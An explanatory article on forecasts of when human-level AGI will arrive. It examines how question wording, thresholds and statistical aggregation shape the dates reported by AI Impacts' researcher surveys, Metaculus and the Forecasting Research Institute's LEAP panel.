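# Forecasts of when the components of human-level AGI will work and when it could be publicly demonstrated

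## The components, the working system and the public demonstration

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a very wide range of mental work. Since the field began in the 1950s, AI researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive, and AI companies, professional forecasters and governments now do the same. Their 2026 forecasts range from the next year or two to well past 2050.

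According to one summary of the shorter forecasts, the hardware and software that human-level AGI needs will exist by about 2030, and somebody will demonstrate an AGI publicly in the early to mid 2030s. A forecaster who publishes a single "AGI date" may mean either of these events or something else.

### Four events behind one date

A component here is hardware or a software ability that a forecaster thinks AGI needs, such as enough computing power or memory that lasts from one task to the next. All the components could exist in different laboratories before anybody combined them. The working system is the first to combine them and meet a stated threshold for AGI, whether or not outsiders know of it. A public demonstration is evidence, open to outsiders, that a system meets the threshold. A company could provide this evidence by letting independent examiners test a model that it never sells.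 Wide use means that ordinary firms and households use the system routinely.

The components have to work before the whole system can, and the system has to work before anyone can honestly demonstrate it. Wide use can come before or after the demonstration. For example, millions of people might use a system for a year before anyone gathered evidence good enough to persuade a sceptic that it was an AGI.

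In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages. "Capability existence" is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. "Operational deployment" is when widely used products and workflows include that ability. "Societal transformation onset" is when the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

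The working system belongs to the capability existence stage, and wide use belongs to operational deployment. Components come before all three stages. Sarma and colleagues discuss them in a footnote about frameworks that define AGI by its inputs, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. They treat input thresholds as a rough aid to policy, because the amount of computing doesn't determine what a system can do and companies often don't disclose the figures. Public demonstration has no stage of its own but falls somewhere after capability existence. Sarma and colleagues are unsure that a controlled evaluation could ever establish that a system is AGI, since benchmarks can show skill at narrow tasks, but broad ability in the real world may be hard to verify in a laboratory.

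Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. History is a poor guide to how long the economic effects will take to follow the capability. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

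The wording of a forecasting question determines which event people are forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked about 39 tasks and told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. A task can be feasible in that sense before anyone has built such a system, so the answers are closer to dates for components than to dates for a working system.

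Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with strong records on short-run questions, forecast when somebody would develop a working system able to pass a demanding Turing test, in which expert judges try hard to identify the machine. They took the idea from a question that Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, put to users of the forecasting platform Metaculus. Barnett's question also requires a public announcement, so an AGI that its maker kept secret would count only under Samotsvety's version.

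In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated when more than half of their panel would agree that AGI exists. Only a commercially available system could qualify, so their forecasts include the time needed to invent AGI, release it as a product and convince most of the panel.

### How good is good enough

Each forecaster also has to set a threshold, and Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or related concepts in current use. Even the same term can have different meanings. Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports their 2012 and 2013 survey of experts. They defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues kept the term but required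 the machine to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. From here on, HLMI has that stricter meaning unless otherwise stated.

In an interview, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and said he expected "full AGI" three to six years after that (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*).

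| Threshold | Work that counts | Standard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI as Müller and Bostrom first defined it | Most human professions | A typical person |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, and highly autonomous |
| Minimal AGI, as The Decoder reports it | Thinking tasks that most people typically do | Ordinary competence |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
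| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all thinking tasks | The best human professionals |
| HLMI in the survey by Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| Full AGI, as The Decoder reports it | All human thinking, including new scientific theories and symphonies | The most exceptional human achievements |

The choice of definition can move a forecast by a decade, even between people who expect the same progress. In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben both expect AI to handle most office jobs as well as a typical employee in 2029 and to match the best specialists in every office job in 2033. They also both expect it to do all work, including plumbing and surgery, better and more cheaply than people in 2039, once robots have caught up. Ana defines AGI as a competent office worker, so she answers 2029, while Ben defines it as a replacement for all human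 labour and answers 2039. A newspaper would therefore present them as an optimist and a sceptic, although they agree about what AI will do.

Real forecasters show the same effect on a smaller scale. On Metaculus in late 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for general AI by Barnett's stricter definition. In surveys of researchers, changes in wording alone have shifted the median by decades.

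Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the British careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares groups that used roughly the same threshold as Metaculus. In 2022, the median forecast among 33 superforecasters (people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments) was a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety gave about 28 percent by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and probably accounts for part of the difference. But Sarma and colleagues also describe people with similar training, in the same organisations, who reach very different conclusions from the same data.

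### What a median leaves open

A single-year forecast is shorthand for a spread of probability over many years. F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by year t. It starts near zero and never falls. The median is the year F reaches 50 percent. The quartiles are the years it reaches 25 and 75 percent, and half of the probability lies between them.

In a mid-2026 snapshot of Barnett's question, the Metaculus median for the announcement was February 2033, with a one-in-four chance that it would come before the end of March 2029 and a one-in-four chance that it would come after June 2041. A lognormal curve through these three points, counting from mid-2026, puts roughly 22 percent of the probability before the end of 2028 and 20 percent after 2045, so the 2033 median is not a reason to dismiss either possibility.

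By the later snapshot, the median had moved to November 2030 and the quartiles to March 2028 and October 2036. The new median is well within the earlier interquartile range, so the shift does not prove that the earlier forecast was bad.

Survey researchers have to build such curves from a few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent either for the years by which HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, or for the chance that it would arrive within three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They fitted a standard curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, so a headline could cite either year.

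Medians can also differ greatly from means. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose years from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers account for the gap. Both figures exclude the seven people who ticked "never".

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, which they thought 80 percent likely. An expert who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). Under the same assumption, the panel gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2065, which becomes 60 percent without the assumption (0.8 × 0.75). The unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

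The probability of AGI can also vary from year to year. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, gives 40 percent to a fast scenario in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30 percent to a medium one, before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else. The reasoning is that computing power and the number of AI researchers can't keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. Either AI becomes good enough by about 2028 to 2032 to fund and help with its own improvement, or progress slows and the chance of AGI in any given year drops. The author says his figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

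### Where the two dates come from

The closest early source for the component date is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasts, he expected the hardware and software for human-level intelligence by 2029. He also expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, which leaves almost no time between having the components and demonstrating that they work.

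Few surveys have asked for dates for the components alone. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes one from 2005, in which William Bainbridge asked 26 technology experts when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain. Their median answer was 2085. He did not ask when anyone would build the machine or demonstrate it publicly.

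No published survey appears to include both a component date and a demonstration date from the same people. The closest is a vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Müller and Bostrom later obtained and published the results. Of 89 people who answered one question, 49 percent thought scientists would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought within 50 years, or already did. Of 123 who answered another, only 19 percent thought machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years. The audience evidently expected a long wait between understanding the brain and building such a machine. But different numbers of people answered the two questions, neither question was about a public demonstration, and developers built today's leading models without any such understanding of the brain.

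Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first …* (2020) has two dates close to 2030 and the mid 2030s, which are easy to misread because both are estimates for a single event that includes the demonstration. Users had to guess what date top forecasters would give, two years later, for the first AGI to be "developed and demonstrated". Their median guess was May 2035, and the date that settled the question was June 2030.

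A reader therefore gets the gap of a few years in the two-date claim by combining separate forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power, which project when computers will match some estimate of what a brain does, give central dates around 2030 when analysts use recent trends. The mid-2026 Metaculus median of February 2033 is about three years after that, but the two figures come from different people using different methods and thresholds. The gap almost disappears if the later Metaculus median of November 2030 is used instead, even if nobody changed their mind about how long a company would take to demonstrate a finished system.

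Subtracting the median date for the components from the median date for the demonstration would mislead even if both medians came from one person. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely. In the first, the components exist in 2028 and the demonstration follows in 2034. In the second, the years are 2030 and 2031. In the third, both events happen in 2040. Her median dates are 2030 for the components and 2034 for the demonstration, four years apart. But the delays are six years, one year and zero, so her median delay is one year. Researchers would have to ask forecasters directly how long they expect the delay to be.

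## How AI researchers answer when asked for a date

AI Impacts runs the largest long-running survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it held in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The date people most often quote from the series, 2047, comes from the 2023 round. It was calculated from the combined answers, so any given respondent, or even all of them, may not have named that year. The date depends on whom AI Impacts asked, how it worded the question and how it combined the answers, and some of those choices move it by decades.

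### From 20,000 invitations to three numbers each

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take a survey. It invited everyone it could find contact details for who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Its 2022 survey had covered only two of the conferences. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to open it, according to the *FAQ* that the survey's leader, Katja Grace, wrote in 2025 to answer critics. The team also paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, took part.

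Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI and another 774 answered one about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work valued because a human does it, such as jury service.

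In a second random split, half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed periods. The periods were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation.

The form of the question made a large difference. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) published the raw answers. Among people who had to supply years, the median answer put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 20 years away. Among people who had to supply probabilities, the median answer was only 30 percent for 20 years and reached 50 percent at 40 years. The forms were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found the same two-to-one ratio, with HLMI 17 years away (2040) on one form and 34 years away (2057) on the other. They don't know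 which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

### Three respondents worked by hand

Suppose a respondent named Dana gets the form that asks for years. She gives HLMI a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 50 percent within 30 and 90 percent within 70. These are three points on her probability curve F(t), where t is the number of years after the survey. To combine her answers with other people's, the researchers need the rest of the curve.

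They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that all start at zero on the day of the survey. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. A computer tries different values until the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers add up to as little as possible. In Dana's case, a shape of 2 and a scale of 18 years work well. For a shape of 2, the formula is:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/18) × e^(−t/18)

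At 30 years, t/18 is 1.667 and e^(−1.667) is 0.189. F(30) is therefore 1 − 2.667 × 0.189, or 0.496, close to the 50 percent Dana gave. The same calculation gives 11 percent at 10 years and 90 percent at 70.

Eli gets the form that asks for probabilities, and his answers match the medians from the real survey: 10 percent within 10 years, 30 percent within 20 and 50 percent within 40. The closest gamma curve gives roughly 13, 27 and 51 percent. The fit isn't exact because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not three.

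Some of the actual errors in fit are much worse. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave the event a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years. The fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 percent, which reduces the respondent's doubt from 10 percent to 0.02 percent. The fitting method allows this because it gives an error of five percentage points the same weight at 50 percent as at 99 percent.

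Finally, Grace and colleagues average the curves for each year and report the year in which the mean reaches 50 percent. Suppose a third respondent, Farah, gives HLMI a 90 percent chance of arriving within 10 years. For 2033, ten years after the survey, the three curves are at 11, 13 and 90 percent, and their mean is 38 percent. The median is only 13 percent, so a researcher who used medians would describe the same group as sceptical that HLMI will arrive by 2033.

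### The dates since 2016

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then became 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The larger sample doesn't explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the newly added venues answered much like the others. They also tested the change among respondents whose form asked for years, and it was far too large to be due to chance.

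Respondents changed their minds less about individual abilities. Both rounds included the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. The predicted dates for these tasks moved an average of one year earlier, although 11 moved later. Researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for a large shift. But the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, and the answers about particular tasks don't explain such a big change.

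AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish the report until around September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The summary doesn't give a year for HLMI or full automation, so it doesn't show how much the forecasts have shifted since 2023.

For at least one hard task, the new forecasts were no earlier than the old ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The 2023 figure was 27 years, or 2050. The two figures may come from different ways of combining answers, so the four-year difference is weak evidence of a change in opinion. OpenAI announced an AI solution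 to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, around when the report came out.

### Why "all tasks" came 69 years before "all occupations"

In 2023 the averaged forecast for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, and the gap was longer than 60 years in the two earlier rounds. The gap should be much shorter, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, perhaps after a short delay. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so the groups should have been similar.

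Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the reason. They suggest several:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a ban on AI research could therefore give a later date for full automation.
- Before the question about full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their answers later.
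- Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have dated the year when employers replace people, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible.

The survey's other answers don't fit the explanation about physical work well. If that explanation were right, it would be easier to use 2047 as a date for AGI, since most definitions of AGI leave out manual labour. But when respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), so they weren't thinking mainly of manual work. Respondents who dated physical tasks didn't expect them to take a century either, and gave machines an even chance of being able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years.

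The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Respondents who have just named the job that will be hardest to automate have a specific obstacle in mind, whereas "every task" is abstract and easy to pass over. AI Impacts could test this by placing the same list of occupations before the HLMI question. Fear of disruption probably explains less, because respondents would have to think a lasting collapse of science quite likely for it to move the median by 69 years.

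Whatever caused the gap between the two dates, few respondents can have had a settled view of when machines will outdo people at everything. If they had, they would have given nearly the same answer to two questions about nearly the same event. Many probably worked out a date on the spot, using whatever the wording brought to mind. That is a reason to distrust 2047 as much as 2116, because both dates come from the same population in the same month.

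The survey also contains a third, indirect estimate. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042, which is close to the HLMI date and far from the one for full automation. This projection covers only the respondents' own specialities and assumes a constant rate of progress, but most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers.

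### Other ways of combining the same answers

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how much the results depend on the method of analysis. He made three changes that affect the numbers. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's answers, took the median of the curves in each year instead of the mean, and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast of full automation.

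| Answers used | Curves | Combined by | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle date for occupations is 2110 in his recalculation, compared with the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. The six-year difference matters little because the curve doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843.

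The new curves changed the combined forecast only slightly, even though the gamma distribution badly distorts some individuals' forecasts. The errors presumably go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

The choice between mean and median matters much more. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that people gave to full automation by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. The mean falls between the clusters, at a probability few respondents gave. The median falls in the larger cluster, and can jump from one to the other within a few decades. The median is therefore lower than the mean in early years and higher in late years. In the table, the pooled forecast takes 55 years to go from 20 to 80 percent, while the published HLMI forecast takes 79.

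Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be misleading, because a few people gave enormous numbers. For a 50 percent chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

Statisticians sometimes recommend a different average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts. If one person says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2 percent. If the second person says 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05 percent, while the geometric one falls to 1 percent. Adamczewski couldn't apply this method directly because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0 or 100 percent in any given year, and a single such curve determines the result. After capping the extreme answers, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as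 if nobody had given a probability below 10 percent or above 90. He thinks that is a lot to ignore in a survey that explicitly asks people for the years when the probability reaches 10 and 90 percent.

He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. Pooling is reasonable if both questions are noisy measurements of one belief, but if respondents understood them as two different events, 2073 doesn't date either one. The reanalysis is therefore better evidence of how much the 2047 date depends on the method of analysis than of any date to replace it.

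His firmest recommendation is to show how much people disagree. The middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1 and 60 percent. Researchers seem not to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, 44 percent answered "not much" and only 10 percent "a lot".

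### The people who didn't answer

About 85 percent of the people invited to the 2023 survey reported in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) didn't take part. One reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. The forecast dates could also skew early if people who think AGI is far away found the subject dull and didn't respond.

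Such a bias could matter a good deal. People who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 18 percent on average. If the researchers who did not respond would have said 10 percent, the average for the whole field would be 0.15 × 18 + 0.85 × 10, or about 11 percent.

A response rate of 15 percent isn't unusual for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which suggests a rate of around 10 percent when a survey invites more than 20,000 people. In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues recruited AI researchers in a similar way and got a 4 percent response rate. But respondents can be unrepresentative even when the response rate is normal, so AI Impacts also looked for direct signs of bias.

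Few people left the survey once they saw what it was about. About 15 percent of those who looked at the first questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95 percent reached the final page, and on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it.

The team also looked up personal details of many people who hadn't responded. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have shifted the results much. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late, but even if nearly everyone invited had studied in Asia, restoring the missing 16 percent would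 move an average date by less than two years (0.16 × 11).

It is harder to check whether respondents' opinions are representative than whether their degrees are. AI Impacts' best test uses respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no strong motive for taking part. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent, the same as everybody else's. This is good evidence that the survey's well-known finding on extinction didn't arise because worried people were more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence about the date forecasts, because people can worry about AGI without expecting it soon, and vice versa.

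Sending reminders can't correct for bias in who was invited to a survey. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field's potential. The invitation list also leaves out engineers at AI companies who don't publish papers, some of whom have seen unreleased models. These two effects probably shift the forecast date in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

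The available evidence suggests that non-response affects the forecasts less than question wording does. The known differences between the people who answered and the people who didn't change the forecast date by a year or two, while changing the form of the answer changes it by 17 years and asking about "occupations" rather than "tasks" changes it by 69.

### 2030 and 2035

The averaged HLMI curve from 2023 reaches 10 percent in 2027, 20 percent in 2031 and 50 percent in 2047. Straight lines between those points give about 18 percent by 2030 and 28 percent by 2035. The curve for full automation doesn't reach 10 percent until 2037. Depending on the curve, the researchers surveyed in 2023 therefore put the chance that machines able to outdo people at everything will be feasible by 2035 at anywhere from below 10 percent to about 28 percent.

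The answers for these years also depend on how the question is asked. Among people who gave probabilities, the median for 2033 was 10 percent. Among people who gave years, the median was 2028 for a 10 percent chance and 2043 for a 50 percent chance. Interpolating between those years gives about 23 percent for 2033.

The claim that somebody will publicly demonstrate an AGI in the early to mid 2030s is clearly stronger than AI Impacts' survey answers support. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, as HLMI includes all physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A researcher could give HLMI a 28 percent chance by 2035 and give an AGI limited to mental work a much higher one. Another reason is that the answers date from October 2023, and a single year of striking progress had already brought the forecast date in the survey series forward by 13 years. However, a demonstration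 would have to come after the system became feasible, and AI Impacts didn't ask how long after.

The survey seems to give more support to the claim that the components will exist by about 2030. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 narrower tasks at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible within ten years, by 2033. But the chance that all of them will be feasible by then can be lower. If two tasks are unrelated and each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of having both is 25 percent. Even if progress on one task always came with progress on the others, the full set would not be feasible until the last task was.

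The tasks expected to take longest are also among those an AGI would most plausibly need. Respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 12 years (2035), to research and write one in 19 (2042), and to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 22 (2045). Based on these answers alone, one would expect most of the software components by the early 2030s and the last of them more than a decade later.

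## What forecasting panels and the general public expect

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same group of people about AI roughly once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asks them for written reasons and ties part of their pay to accuracy. Most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey, by contrast, gave their dates once and did not have to explain them.

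### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They looked for highly cited computer scientists and economists, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

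Panellists spend far longer on their answers than people usually spend on a poll. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Together with the public, they wrote 1.7 million words explaining their answers.

The experts who took part differed from those the institute invited. About 14 percent of the invited experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 28 percent of participants. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18 percent of the invited experts but only 8 percent of participants. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to the over-represented group and more to the under-represented one, and the results barely changed.

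The institute pays forecasters for accuracy using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives them their best expected score when they report what they believe. In a common version, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a panellist thinks an event is 70 percent likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90 percent, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25.

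Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for questions about next year but badly for questions about 2050, because nobody can score those answers for decades. Murphy and colleagues hope to get around this by checking whether the people who do best on short-run questions also hold distinctive views about the long run.

Surveying the same people twice makes it easier to tell a change of mind from a change in who answered. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked people to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most individuals moved by less than one level.

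### A 2050 median that means about 2057

LEAP's AGI dates come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The baseline is how well professionals performed in 2025.

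A footnote in the institute's summary gives a different definition, under which a commercial system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of skill but doesn't require success in every occupation and sets no limit on cost.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's median year for the agreement was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 percent chance, with 2047 as the year.

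The three-year difference is a poor reason to prefer either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts who made forecasts in 2022 were about equally accurate overall. However, Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress by more than experts had.

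The 2050 median is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so the overall median must be later. Let G(t) be the probability, under the same condition, that the panel has agreed by year t. The overall probability of agreement by year t is then 0.8 × G(t), which reaches 0.5 when G(t) is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent.

The conditional curve reaches 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065. A straight line between these published points reaches 62.5 percent in about 2057. The same method gives an overall 25 percent chance by about 2042. It can't give a year for an overall 75 percent chance, because that would require the 93.75 percent point of the conditional curve, which is far beyond the last published quartile.

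The calculation treats the panel as if it were one expert who held all the median views. Real panellists can combine the same numbers in other ways, as in this invented panel of three:

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | 50% point, if it happens | 75% point, if it happens | Overall 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 100% | 2050 | 2065 | 2050 |
| Jon | 80% | 2040 | 2050 | 2045 |
| Kim | 50% | 2060 | 2080 | End of the century |
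| Median | 80% | 2050 | 2065 | 2050 |

The medians in the middle three columns match LEAP's, but the median of the panellists' own overall dates is 2050, not 2057. If Ida and Kim swapped their conditional dates, and Jon gave 2050 and 2065, the published medians would stay the same but the median overall date would be 2060. It is impossible to tell which case is closer to the truth without the individual answers, so 2057 is accurate to within several years at best.

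However the answers are combined, they give little support to the idea that AGI will be publicly demonstrated in the early to mid 2030s. Multiplying the medians gives a 20 percent chance that the panel will agree by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The averaged curve from AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of even HLMI, which includes physical work, at about 28 percent by 2035. One would expect a panel answering more than two years later, about mental work alone, to give earlier dates.

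Part of the explanation may be statistical, because a minority who expect AGI very soon influence AI Impacts' averaged curve more than LEAP's medians. The many economists and policy researchers on LEAP's panel probably aren't the reason, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of different kinds of expert in the first three waves. A more likely reason is that LEAP's panellists had to forecast when their colleagues would agree that AGI had been achieved.

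### Waiting for most of the panel to agree

Suppose a panellist named Lena thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a system meeting LEAP's definition will be on sale by 2035. If it is, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that most of the panel will already accept it as AGI. If it isn't, she thinks there is a 2 percent chance that most of them will wrongly believe it is. Her answer for 2035 should be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 19 percent. A reader who takes that 19 percent as her probability of AGI will think she is much more sceptical than she is.

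The gap could be long because the definition is hard to check. To be confident that a system qualifies, a panellist would need evidence for every mainly non-physical occupation, including accountants, judges and architects. Doubts about a few occupations would be enough for the panellist to withhold agreement. The institute fixed the human standard at 2025 levels, which stops the target from rising as people work with better AI tools. But by 2050 it may be hard to establish how well a good architect worked in 2025 without those tools.

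A forecast for 2065 is partly a guess about who will be on the panel then and how they will interpret the question. The panel's experts had an average age of 37 when the first wave ran, so by 2065 their average age will be in the late seventies.

On the other hand, panellists could agree early if they are impressed by a system that falls short in some occupations they know little about. This possibility would raise the answer only slightly for someone like Lena. It would matter more for a panellist who thinks AGI itself is very unlikely by the date in question but expects colleagues to be too easily impressed.

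Like LEAP, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked about agreement. It asked the people it canvassed whether there would be "scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved". *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that 45 percent thought this somewhat or very likely and 49 percent thought it somewhat or very unlikely. These shares can't be converted into a probability, because someone who thinks consensus is 55 percent likely and someone who is nearly certain of it both count as "likely". Still, a group whose typical member gave consensus only a 20 percent chance would be unlikely to split so evenly.

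LEAP's date is probably too late to compare directly with forecasts of a working system, though the institute hasn't measured by how much. It is a better estimate of when experts will no longer seriously dispute that AGI exists. A company could publicly demonstrate a qualifying system years earlier, and a demonstration of a system not yet on sale wouldn't count for LEAP's forecast.

### The dispute over "slow, moderate, rapid"

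In its first wave, LEAP asked a similar question about a much closer date, the end of 2030. Panellists read three scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance of being the closest match to the world and the slow one a 28 percent chance, which leaves 49 percent for the moderate one.

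The institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had taken place. The 23 percent was their answer for the rapid scenario. It wasn't an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030, though it looked like one because the rapid scenario is close to what many people mean by AGI.

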